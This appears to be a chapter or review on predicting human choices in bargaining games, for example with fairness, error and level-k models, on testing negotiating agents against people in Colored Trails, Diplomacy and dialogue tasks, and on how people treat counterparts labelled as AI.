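Varying the proposer's alternatives is a better test, because it leaves the responder's own gain unchanged. If responders were selfish and refused only by mistake, they would refuse equally often whatever the alternative. But responders in Falk and colleagues' experiment refused an 8-2 split far more often when the proposer could have offered an even one.

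The logit formula also limits how much errors by selfish players can explain. Accepting a positive offer pays more than refusing it, so a selfish responder accepts at least half the time. The Kenyan farmers who refused every offer of 10% were therefore not just making selfish mistakes. A proposer's most profitable offer to a selfish responder is at most about $2.18 out of $10, however precise the responder is, because precise responders accept smaller offers and imprecise ones hardly react to a better offer. But real proposers offer about $4 on average.

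A model that combines fairness and error comes closer. A responder with an α of 1 is indifferent between accepting and refusing $3.33. With a precision of 1, the responder accepts $3 about 27% of the time, $3.33 half the time and $4 about 88% of the time. The proposer's best offer is now about $4.25, because an offer at the threshold is refused too often.

Generous offers raise another identification problem, because proposers may like being generous or may wrongly expect responders to refuse smaller offers. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, tried to separate these explanations using a game in which players traded coloured chips they needed to cross a board. Their model had one set of weights for what the proposer wanted and another for what the proposer thought the responder wanted. They proved that no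 two different choices of these weights would produce the same behaviour across all possible offers.

They then fitted several versions of the model to 536 proposals. The table shows how well each version predicted proposals it had not seen.

| Assumption about proposers | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Their beliefs about responders may be wrong | 4.07 |
| Their beliefs about responders are correct | 4.09 |
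| They don't think about responders at all | 4.42 |
| They think responders want what they themselves want | 4.50 |
| They choose at random | 5.01 |

Proposers' beliefs seem to have been nearly right, and the gap between the first two rows is too small to show that they were wrong at all. A model with a bad theory of what people believe did worse than a model with no such theory. Ficici and Pfeffer also point out that a proposer may offer more to avoid the risk of a refusal, and their model did not include this caution.

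### A few steps of reasoning

People can also choose carefully but think only a few steps ahead. Level-k models sort players by how many steps they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players and chooses at random or by some simple rule. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on.

Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game to reveal these steps. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The obvious request is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. The most common request in their experiment was 17. In the Nash equilibrium, players choose at random among the numbers from 15 to 20, and they choose 15 or 16 half the time.

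Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model. Each player thinks the others are spread across all the lower levels, and level-0 players choose at random. The average level is often about 1.5, which implies that 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. In the shekel game, a level-3 player in this model asks for 18 rather than 17 because they expect to meet more level-1 than level-2 players.

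Short-sighted reasoning could explain some of the odd refusals in alternating-offer bargaining. Some players may have refused because the offer angered them, and others because they failed to work out how much the delay would cost them. An agent could reduce the second kind of refusal by explaining the cost of delay, but this would do little about the anger.

### Predictions across thousands of games

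Until recently, researchers tested these models on small collections of games. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, used 2,416 games in which each player had two options. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in the United States, who faced a new opponent in every game and saw no results until the end.

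Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict people's choices directly from the payoffs. They then measured how much of the network's improvement over random guessing each theory achieved.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoning, with logit error and a dislike of risk | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with error and beliefs about others' error that vary by game | 96% |
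| The same, but with depth of reasoning also varying by game | 97% |

A simple model in which people make errors and think one step ahead therefore does far better than equilibrium. The last two models combine theory with machine learning. A neural network takes each game as input and sets quantities such as the player's precision, and the theory uses these to predict a choice. These models work better because people make more errors in harder games. People also took longer over games that Zhu and colleagues classed as complex and, in a second experiment with 500 new games, felt less sure of their choices in complex games. These correlations were modest, at 0.21 to 0.24.

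Inequality between the players' payoffs was one of the features linked to error. None of the models in the table allows a player to care about what the other gets, so some of the error in these models could be fairness. Even 93,460 choices can't separate fairness from error if the model leaves one of them out.

### Outside the training games

The neural network's success also depends on the test games being much like those it learned from. An agent often negotiates under rules that its data don't cover.

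Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tested predictions in such unfamiliar games. They created 883,320 variants of the shekel game by changing the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and how players could earn it. In some variants, both players got the bonus if they chose the same number. People played 1,490 randomly selected variants, and Manning and Horton compared how much probability each method had given to people's choices.

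Their own method used a language model, GPT-4o, which they told to reason to different depths. They had chosen the mix of depths to match the original shekel experiment. On average, the method gave people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as Nash equilibrium did and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model. A guess that treated every option as equally likely also did better than both theories, and the method gave people's choices only 1.22 times as much probability as that guess did. The cognitive hierarchy model might have done better with an average level fitted to these games, but an agent facing an unfamiliar game would have no data for fitting it.

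Manning and Horton also showed that a perfect fit to one experiment doesn't guarantee good predictions in another. They gave the language model instructions such as "You always pick 17" and mixed these until the answers matched the original experiment exactly. When they changed the rules, the answers stayed the same, and the mixture predicted people's choices worse than GPT-4o did without special instructions. Instructions about depth of reasoning worked better under the changed rules because they describe a way of choosing rather than a particular answer.

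Research on gambles helps explain when learned models fail. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) predicted the sure amount of money that people considered as good as a given gamble. They compared economic theories of risk with flexible algorithms that learn patterns without such a theory. The algorithms predicted slightly better for most groups when trained and tested on the same group, but were less reliable than the theories when tested on a new one. On new groups, the error of a leading economic theory was typically 1.02 to 2.62 times the lowest achievable error, compared with 1.02 to 6.42 times for one of the algorithms.

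The difference almost disappeared when all the groups had faced the same gambles, so the algorithms worked well for new people but less well for new problems. If bargaining works the same way, an agent that learned from bicycle sales in one city might do well in another, but fail if the rules changed to let sellers make counter-offers. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites similar evidence from cash-transfer programmes, where economic models gave better policy advice in new settings. It cautions that researchers need more studies to know how general this is.

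### Centaur and its critics

Training a model on enough different situations might leave fewer that are new to it. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments.

Centaur gave a typical probability of 64% to the choices made by people outside its training data, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 56% for the original Llama. Centaur also predicted people well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task or added a third option, and in kinds of experiment that were not in its training data, including some economic games.

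Critics doubt that Centaur uses the task itself to predict what people will do. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of its advantage comes from patterns in a person's previous choices, such as a habit of pressing the same button. Centaur still beat the specialised models in some tasks when it had no task description, but it did worse than them in others when it couldn't see the earlier choices. This matters for an agent that deals with each seller only once, because it has none of that seller's earlier choices to learn from.

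Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". A model that followed the new instruction would have predicted J every time. Centaur still predicted what people had done under the original instructions, and did so better than the specialised models. Its predictions were less accurate than with the original instructions, so it had made some use of the instructions.

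Oh and Gobet (2026) partly answer the critics in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then hid what people had seen and what feedback they had received, but left their choices visible. Hiding this information removed about 76% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so the models were not relying on past choices alone.

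On familiar experiments in the same study, all 14 trained models beat the best model without this training, but only three did so on 18 experiments outside the training set. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models can be trusted for the kinds of experiment they learned from but have not been validated for others.

Other objections concern whether Centaur resembles a human mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism for it. An agent that needs only a prediction doesn't need a mechanism, but having one would help it judge when the prediction is likely to fail.

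### Long games with people

Most of the experiments so far involve one decision or a short series of them. In longer games, an agent also has to fit in with habits that people have developed together.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies to do well, but can betray them. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

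Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained a no-press Diplomacy agent by self-play, meaning it played against copies of itself and saw no human games. In a two-player version, where the zero-sum guarantee applies, it played better than people. In the seven-player game, its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, probably because Diplomacy has many equilibria and self-play had led the agent towards one that human players don't use.

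An agent that simply copied people would fit in better, but it would also copy their mistakes. Jacob and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with planning. First, they trained a program to predict how likely people are to choose each action a, which gives the human probabilities h(a). The agent then chooses its own probabilities, p(a), to maximise

expected value − λ × KL(p, h)

where KL(p, h), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from h. It is the sum over all actions of p(a) × ln(p(a)/h(a)), and is zero if the two are the same. The weight λ sets the penalty for departing from human play. If Q(a) is the expected value of action a, the solution is to make p(a) proportional to

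h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B is worth two points more. With a λ of 5, the agent chooses B 14% of the time. This rises to 45% with a λ of 1 and to 86% with a λ of 0.5. If people chose both actions equally often, the formula would reduce to logit with a precision of 1/λ. The agent can use the same calculation to predict other players, assuming they mostly follow human habits but notice when another move is much better.

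In no-press Diplomacy, this method predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did, and played much better. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues extended it to build Diplodocus, an agent that learned from self-play while staying close to human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. The same year, Meta's Cicero combined similar planning with conversation. Across 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

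The same problem can arise when the players share a goal. Carroll and colleagues (2019) built a cooking task, based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players work in one kitchen and score points together by delivering soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but badly with a program that imitated people. Agents trained with an imitation of human play did better with that program and, by a smaller margin, with real people.

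Expecting an ideal partner could cause trouble. Suppose two copies of an agent have learned to walk clockwise around a narrow kitchen. If a person walks the other way, an agent that expects perfect coordination may stand and wait for them to move. The person hasn't learned the same convention, but is not being selfish or unfair.

Strouse and colleagues (2021) later trained an agent to cooperate in this task without any human data. It practised with many different partners, including versions of them saved early in their training, when they were still unskilled. It worked better with people than agents trained by self-play or with a model that imitated human play did. Experience with varied and imperfect partners can therefore partly replace a model of human behaviour.

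People also learn during a long game, so an agent needs to predict how they will change. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues had 304 people play 50 rounds as attackers of a computer network. In each round, a program turned some of the network's targets into traps. People averaged 612 points against a program that never moved its traps, 248 against one that placed them at random according to an equilibrium strategy, and 173 against one that adapted to their attacks. The equilibrium strategy assumed a single round against a fully rational attacker, who would have averaged about 447 points over 50 rounds. Models of learning from experience best predicted what people did.

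Since 2022, many researchers have turned from agents built for one game to general language models, but these don't automatically model people well. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading language models won more often than people at repeated rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites evidence that more capable models play closer to Nash equilibrium and less like people. An agent that predicts a person's move from what it would do itself could therefore overestimate that person's strategic skill.

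Wang and colleagues also used AI to search for short, readable programs that predict each player's next move. The best programs for people and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned which moves had paid off and tracked the opponent's habits, but the one for Gemini tracked them in more detail. The programs predicted behaviour better than equilibrium or a standard theory of learning did. A designer can read and check such a program, unlike the inside of a neural network, before an agent relies on it.

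### Data constrained by theory

A third option is for an agent to predict people from data and use theory to constrain the prediction, instead of treating them as fair-minded or as rational equilibrium players. In the best models of Zhu and colleagues, a neural network sets a player's precision and a theory of choice determines the rest of the prediction. The method of Jacob and colleagues starts from what people usually do and adjusts for what each action is worth.

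For the bicycle sale, an agent could use records of which prices similar sellers accepted to estimate α and precision in a model with both inequity aversion and error. The theory behind the model would stop the agent concluding from a few odd refusals that sellers prefer $3 to $4. It would also let the agent predict responses to offers that nobody in the records had made.

The more closely the records match the sale, the less the agent should rely on the theory. If they contain thousands of sales under the same rules, it should trust observed acceptance rates even where they contradict the theory. If the sale has new rules, such as a deadline or a chance to make a counter-offer, it should rely more on theories that have predicted the effect of similar changes. It should also allow for a wide range of responses, since both equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model did worse than a uniform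 guess in Manning and Horton's unfamiliar games.

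## Bargaining agents tested against people

In *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (2004), Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues built an agent that combined a theory of fairness with data on people's past choices to learn which offers other people would accept. They tested it against people and compared its earnings with those of human proposers and of two agents that followed game theory.

### The Colored Trails game

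Grosz and Kraus designed Colored Trails, a board game about trading resources. In this version, two players each started with four coloured chips on a board of 16 coloured squares and tried to reach a goal square. To move to a neighbouring square, a player had to hand in a chip of that square's colour. Reaching the goal earned 100 points and each unused chip earned 5. A player who fell short lost 10 points for every square still to go.

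Players often lacked a colour they needed. One player, the proposer, could suggest any exchange of chips, and the other, the responder, could accept or refuse but not make a counter-offer. After a refusal, both players moved as far as their original chips allowed. The game resembles the ultimatum game, except that each player has a fallback score and a good trade can increase their combined score.

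### How the agent predicted acceptance

The agent described each possible trade by four features:

- Own gain: the responder's score with the trade minus their score without it
- Joint gain: the two players' gains added together
- Advantage in outcome: the responder's final score minus the proposer's
- Advantage in trade: the responder's gain minus the proposer's gain

The last two features are cruder than Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, because a responder who values them always wants to be further ahead.

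The agent multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results to get the responder's utility from accepting. It then used the logit formula to convert this utility into a probability of acceptance, which is one half when the utility is zero.

People differ in their weights, but the agent met each person too rarely to learn that person's weights. Gal and colleagues assumed that responders belonged to a few types, each with its own weights. Since the responder's type was unknown, the agent averaged its predictions across the types according to how common each was. It then chose the trade with the highest expected score, using the same rule as V(x) in the bicycle sale.

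To learn the types, Gal and colleagues had 32 people play 192 games with one another. A program started with rough guesses about the types and estimated how likely each response was to have come from each type. It adjusted the weights to fit the responses better, then repeated both steps. When Gal and colleagues allowed three types, the program gave one almost no probability, so they used two, with shares of 36% and 63%. Both types put a lot of weight on joint gain. The smaller group cared more about advantage in outcome, and the larger group about advantage in trade.

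These weights are a poor guide to what people care about. Own gain is always half the sum of joint gain and advantage in trade, so those three features contain only two independent pieces of information. This doesn't matter to an agent that needs only the predictions.

### Results on 21 boards

Ten new people took part in the test. On each of 21 boards, a human proposer and three computer proposers faced the same situation with different human responders. Gal and colleagues led participants to believe that every partner was human, because they expected people to behave differently with a computer. The results may therefore not apply to an agent that reveals it is a computer.

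The equilibrium agent asked for the trade that was best for itself without leaving the responder worse off. The Nash bargaining agent chose the trade that maximised the product of the two players' gains. John Nash had shown that only this solution satisfies certain axioms about reasonable bargains.

| Proposer | Total points | Average per board | Offers accepted | Offers refused | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
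| Social-preference agent | 2,880 | 137 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 116 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining agent | 2,400 | 114 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Equilibrium agent | 2,100 | 100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The social-preference agent earned 37% more than the equilibrium agent and 18% more than people did, though its lead over people was significant only at the 10% level. The agent took more risks than people did. Responders refused only one human offer, which suggests that people often offered more than they needed to.

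On one board, the proposer would have scored 75 and the responder 150 without a trade. The table shows what each proposer offered.

| Proposer | Proposer's score | Responder's score | Proposer's gain | Responder's gain | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium agent | 180 | 155 | 105 | 5 | Refused |
| Social-preference agent | 170 | 170 | 95 | 20 | Accepted |
| Person | 170 | 170 | 95 | 20 | Accepted |
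| Nash bargaining agent | 150 | 190 | 75 | 40 | Accepted |

The equilibrium agent tried to get 10 more points than the social-preference agent but ended up with 95 fewer. If responders always accept a 170-170 split, asking for 180 yields more points on average only if they accept it more than 90% of the time.

Gal and colleagues took the refusal as a sign that responders cared about equal outcomes. But the responder gave up only 5 points by refusing, so a selfish person could easily have done it by mistake. Fehr and Schmidt's model doesn't readily explain the refusal. Accepting would have put the responder 25 points behind, but refusing left them 75 points ahead, which inequity-averse people also dislike. In the model, the responder refuses only if α is greater than 0.2 + 3β, which is true of just one of its four types, the 10% of people with an α of 4. Resentment may be a better explanation,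 because the proposer was claiming 105 of the 110 points the trade would create.

The test also had no agent that treated responders as selfish but prone to error. Such an agent would have avoided offers that gave the responder only 5 points, and might have closed much of the gap. The totals show that an agent loses points by expecting people to accept any small gain, but not how much of the social-preference agent's lead came from modelling fairness.

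### Asking better-off people for a favour

Trades that made the responder worse off provide better evidence for the fairness part of the model. On one board, the proposer would have scored 45 and the responder 170 without a trade. The social-preference agent proposed an exchange that would change the scores to 70 and 150, so the responder would give up 20 points for the proposer to gain 25. The other two computer agents could not have proposed this trade, because they considered only trades that didn't lower the responder's score.

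The agent asked for favours of this kind four times, and people agreed every time. Only one person had accepted such a trade in the training games, but the agent could still predict that others would, because its model allowed for people who care about joint gain and don't mind a loss that leaves them well ahead.

These acceptances are unlikely to be errors by a selfish responder. Under the logit formula, a selfish responder accepts a losing trade less than half the time, so the probability of four independent acceptances in a row is less than 1 in 16. An inequity-averse responder with a β above 0.44 would accept the trade from 170 points to 150, because it reduces their lead from 125 points to 80. About 40% of people in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution have a β that high.

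Four requests are too few to estimate how often people would agree. If the other three were worth about as much as this one, the favours account for roughly 100 points of the agent's 440-point lead over human proposers.

### The same bargain as a task or a table

How fairly people bargain can depend on how the choice is presented. *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks* (Gal, Grosz and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which 16 people bargained by trading chips in Colored Trails. Another 16 faced the same bargains as a table of payoffs, with one entry for each possible trade.

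| | Average gain proposers asked for | Average gain they offered responders | Equilibrium offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading chips | 82.3 | 47.6 | 13 |
| Choosing from a table | 98.0 | 36.0 | 57 |

With the table, people's average offer was statistically indistinguishable from the equilibrium offer, which would have given proposers about 100 points and responders 37. Proposers who traded chips were more generous. Those who could look up the payoffs were about as generous as those who couldn't, so the difference did not arise because the table made payoffs easier to see.

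Gal and colleagues suggest that proposers who used the table may have worried less about refusals than people do in the ultimatum game, because they had a fallback score. But those who traded chips had the same fallback, so it doesn't explain the difference between the groups. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an agent should learn from people who saw the bargain in the form its counterparts will see. People may bargain harder on a website that lists every possible deal with its price than in a conversation about what each side needs.

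### Repeated play and beliefs about others

People who meet again can reward or punish each other for what happened last time. Gal and Pfeffer (2007), in *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation*, included this reciprocity in a model of people's choices over several rounds. Players in the model weigh a wish to repay past treatment against the effect their choice will have on later rounds. The model predicted behaviour better than models without reciprocity and better than several kinds of equilibrium. The study tested these predictions, not how much an agent earned.

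Gal and colleagues (2010) tested an agent in repeated play with 54 students in Israel. Players could break their agreements by sending fewer chips than they had promised, or none. The agent tracked how helpful and reliable each person was. It kept its promises to reliable people, sent nothing to most of the unreliable ones, and sometimes sent those in between only part of what it had promised. The researchers wrote these rules and set the weights by hand instead of learning them from data.

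The agent averaged 143 points, compared with 136 for people who played one another, but the difference was not statistically significant. It clearly outscored people when both players needed chips from each other, 163 to 131. In those games, its offers gave both sides more than human offers did, and it reached the goal 90% of the time, compared with 67% for people. When only the agent needed help, it averaged 82 points, compared with 102 for people in the same position, though this difference could also be due to chance.

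An agent may also need to predict what people believe about others. In the experiment by Ficici and Pfeffer described earlier, the responder could also receive an offer from a third player. The proposer didn't know which chips that player had, so they had to guess how tempting the rival offer would be. In a companion paper, *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information* (2008), the same researchers built agents from models of this reasoning and tested them with people. Agents whose models made more accurate predictions got better results.

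### A market in which equilibrium play beat people

Predicting that people will act selfishly works best when they compete, and an agent built on that prediction can do well in such settings. Haim, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Human–computer negotiation in a three player market setting*, used a version of Colored Trails in which two service providers competed for one customer. They recruited 500 people in Israel, the United States and China.

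The customer started with 24 chips and each provider with 40, and every chip left at the end was worth 5 points. Each provider had its own goal square. If the customer reached one of these squares, the customer and that provider each earned 150 points. The customer had enough chips to reach either goal without trading, but could ask the providers for more chips in return for a commitment. The customer committed to one provider by handing over chips needed to reach the other's goal.

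In equilibrium, the customer gives one provider 11 chips and receives all 40 of that provider's chips. The provider ends with 11 chips and the bonus, together worth 205 points, only 5 more than it started with. The customer ends with 370 points, compared with 225 for going straight to a goal without trading. The customer therefore gets 145 of the provider's 150 bonus points, a split as lopsided as the equilibrium of the ultimatum game.

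An agent that played this strategy as the customer scored much more than people in the same role.

| Country | Equilibrium agent as customer | People as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 403 | 294 |
| United States | 383 | 279 |
| China | 365 | 231 |

The agent led partly because people made mistakes. Some people gave away chips they needed or haggled until the game ended, and in China only 60% of human customers reached a goal. But the agent also beat the average score of the people who did reach one. When the agent was the customer, 69% of games ended in a commitment, compared with 32% of games between people.

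Haim and colleagues think that competition made people accept such poor terms. A provider who refuses the equilibrium offer keeps 200 points instead of getting 205, and if the other provider then accepts it, the outcome is no fairer because the customer still ends with 370. People did seem reluctant to accept, since games with this agent lasted about ten rounds on average, twice as long as games between people.

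This explanation fits the market games described earlier, but the experiment did not test it directly, because it had no version with a single provider. Participants received $12 regardless of their score, so accepting a bad deal cost them no money. Haim and colleagues cite earlier work in which paying people by score made little difference to how they played Colored Trails.

The equilibrium strategy did not give the agent a significant advantage over people when it played a provider. The agent offered all 40 of its chips in exchange for 11 because it expected the other provider to compete just as hard and the customer to always reach the goal. Human providers gave away, on average, only about two chips more than they asked for, so the agent could have offered much less and still won the customer.

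Haim and colleagues improved the provider by making it averse to risk and allowing for customers who might never reach the goal. They used games between people to estimate the chance of success at 60% in China, 83% in Israel and 93% in the United States. For 11 of the customer's chips, the new agent offered 19 chips in China, 26 in Israel and 33 in the United States. It outscored human providers by 240 points to 200 in Israel and by 255 to 220 in China, but had no clear advantage in the United States.

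The researchers then used records of human offers in Israel to find a smaller offer that customers would still accept. The resulting agent offered 21 chips instead of 26. Customers accepted its commitments about as often as before, and its average score rose to 265. An equilibrium strategy can therefore be a good starting point in a competitive market, but the agent still needs data on how hard its human rivals compete and how often customers make mistakes.

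### Dialogue agents that practised on agreeable partners

An agent can also have a bad model of its counterpart even if nobody wrote one down. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate in ordinary English over books, hats and balls. The two sides valued the items differently, and each could earn up to 10 points. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

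Lewis and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate conversations between people, then made two copies of it. One copy stayed fixed and stood in for a human partner. The other, the agent, practised against the fixed copy and learned whatever earned the most points, so the fixed copy was in effect the agent's counterpart model.

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why this went wrong. About 80% of the human conversations ended in agreement, so the imitation learned to agree to almost anything. In one practice conversation, it accepted a deal that gave it nothing and the agent 8 points. The agent therefore learned not to compromise, and real people often walked away from it.

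Chawla and colleagues trained the agent in six ways and tested each version in about 100 conversations with different people. The versions differed in their objective and their practice partner. Half maximised only their own points, and the other half maximised Fehr and Schmidt's utility with α and β both set to 0.75.

| Agent's aim | Practice partner | No agreement | Agent's points | Person's points |
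|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitation of people | 20% | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Own points | Fair agent | 24% | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Own points | Selfish agent | 10% | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Fairness | Imitation of people | 5% | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Fairness | Fair agent | 6% | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Fairness | Selfish agent | 5% | 5.8 | 5.6 |

Fair and selfish agents did not differ significantly in the points they earned overall. Selfish agents earned more per deal (6.8 points on average, compared with 6.3 for fair agents), but they made fewer deals, which offset this advantage. People were also more satisfied with fair agents and liked them better.

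An agent could avoid many of the failures while remaining selfish. One that had practised with a stubborn partner learned that a negotiation could fail, and it made more concessions. It also found trades that suited both sides. In one conversation, the person valued only the book, at 10 points. The agent first asked for the book and the ball but settled for the ball and two hats, so it got 7 points and the person got the full 10.

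These agents used small neural networks that predate today's language models, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the same training mistake could still happen. For example, an agent trained on completed sales may have no data on buyers who left in disgust.

### A recent test with a robot

In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026) varied how a small humanoid robot read a person's mood during a negotiation. Each of 66 students in Turkey bargained with the robot twice over a shared holiday. The robot used the same bargaining strategy both times. It tended to hold firm when the person's face became more positive or animated, and to concede when the face became less so. In one session it read faces with a fixed program, and in the other with a program that adapted to that person.

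With the adaptive program, the robot's average utility rose from 0.73 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Concessions rose from 28% to 37% of people's moves, but people's own utility hardly changed. The robot's gain was small, and uncertain when Keskin and colleagues looked only at first sessions. They also didn't check its emotion readings against an independent measure. The adaptive program produced higher and more variable estimates of how animated people were, so the robot may have benefited from a stronger signal rather than a more accurate one.

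This experiment tested mood reading, not a model of fairness. But researchers could use the same design to compare models of people by having each participant bargain with two agents that differ only in whether they model people as selfish or fair-minded.

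## How people treat a counterpart they know is an AI

Most people in the experiments so far were playing with other people, or thought they were. A model fitted to their behavior may not hold when an agent tells people it is an AI. People might care less about what a machine earns, resent its offers less, or expect it to play differently. Each would change a different part of the model.

### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

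Fu and colleagues compared human and AI counterparts in the three-stage game described earlier, in which two players divide 100 points and selfish equilibrium players would open with an offer of 16. The 78 participants, mostly students in Osaka, formed three groups of 26. In the first group, people played one another. The second group played GPT-5.4, a language model made by OpenAI, and knew that the AI's points would not affect anyone's pay. The third group also played GPT-5.4, but the AI's points could go to a person, because each participant in that group had a 50% chance of receiving what the AI had earned against someone else instead of their own earnings.

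Everyone played ten rounds and was paid for one chosen at random. GPT-5.4 had no memory of earlier rounds, so refusing its offers couldn't make its later offers more generous.

| Counterpart | People's average opening offer | Even splits, out of 130 offers | Unequal opening offers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 41.7 | 27 | 85.3% |
| AI whose points go to nobody | 38.2 | 9 | 86.0% |
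| AI whose points may go to a person | 38.3 | 11 | 97.6% |

("Unequal" here means less than 50 points for the responder.)

People offered the AI about 8% less than they offered one another. This reduction was only about a seventh of the gap between their usual offers and the offer predicted for selfish players. Afterwards, people who had played the AI reported less anger and disappointment, and were slightly more likely to say they had probed for the lowest offer it would take.

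GPT-5.4 refused 17% of unequal offers when its points went to nobody, so making it a low offer was risky. But its counter-offers after a refusal were generous, giving the person 58 points on average and always leaving the AI with less than it would have received by accepting. People who moved first earned an average of 56.3 points against GPT-5.4 and 51.4 against other people.

It's hard to tell from the acceptance rates how people would respond to a really low offer, because GPT-5.4 opened by offering exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 games. Under this game's rules, a responder could not gain by refusing 40. Even so, when the AI's points went to nobody, people refused 14% of its unequal offers. They can't have wanted to take money from a person, so they probably disliked having fewer points than the AI or made a mistake.

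People refused only three times when the AI's points could go to a person, compared with 18 times when they could not. When a person could receive the points, a refusal could hurt someone who had done nothing wrong. The payment rule should have encouraged refusals, because people's own earnings counted only half the time, which halved the expected cost of refusing. But each person made several decisions, and Fu and colleagues treated all the decisions as independent in their test, so the result is less certain than it looks. Participants also had to work out that the AI's points might go to someone else, and many said the rule hardly affected their choices.

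### People labelled as AI

In the Osaka experiment, the AI differed from human players in behaviour as well as name. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* separates the effect of the label from the effect of behaviour by having people play every position. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two members could settle the division. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and the labels stayed the same for ten rounds. Players didn't know their own label, so they couldn't adjust their play to it. Any systematic difference in earnings between players labelled "Human" and players labelled "AI" had to come from how others reacted to the label.

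Among the 2,234 participants, people labelled AI earned 18% less in mixed groups than people labelled human. This gap didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds. Human-labelled proposers offered about 2.4 points to AI-labelled opponents and 3.3 to human-labelled ones. People who didn't know they were labelled AI also offered less to AI-labelled opponents (2.6 points) than to human-labelled ones (3.2).

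Players labelled AI joined the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled Human. This difference accounted for about 29% of the earnings gap between the two groups. The rest arose because players labelled AI received less in the deals they joined, even when all three players agreed. A principal who tracked only how often its agent joined a deal would therefore miss most of the loss.

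Half of the experiment described the AI as acting independently, and the other half said that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 per round with the first description and £0.148 with the second. This is little evidence that delegation narrows the gap, though the data are compatible with it cutting the gap by about half.

The experiment relied on deception, and 9% of those asked said they had doubted that the "AI" players were AI. All the participants were in the United States. Still, the label alone changed offers more in this experiment than a real AI did in Osaka. One possible reason is that players in a group of three can take points from the AI and still reach a deal with the other person.

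### Who receives the machine's earnings

In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) checked the instructions of 160 experiments in which people played with machines. In 132 of them, participants learned nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings, though this detail matters a great deal.

Von Schenk and colleagues then varied this information in an online experiment with 899 decision-makers in the United States. Each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a counterpart. Some choices were dictator games. In others, the counterpart had first made a kind or unkind move. Von Schenk and colleagues fitted the choices to the formula

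utility = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × counterpart's payoff

The weight w can depend on whether the person is ahead or behind, and on whether the counterpart was kind. It corresponds to β in Fehr and Schmidt's model when the person is ahead and to −α when the person is behind.

| Who received the counterpart's earnings | Less selfish option chosen | Weight when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The human counterpart | 29.9% | 0.35 |
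| Another participant, through a machine | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| The machine's programmer | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| The machine | 13.4% | about 0 |
| Nobody | 9.4% | about 0 |
| Participants were not told | 14.5% | about 0 |

A person who is ahead and puts a weight of 0.35 on the counterpart's payoff will give up about £0.53 to raise that payoff by £1. People would give up only about £0.31 when the benefit reached a person through a machine, and almost nothing when no person benefited.

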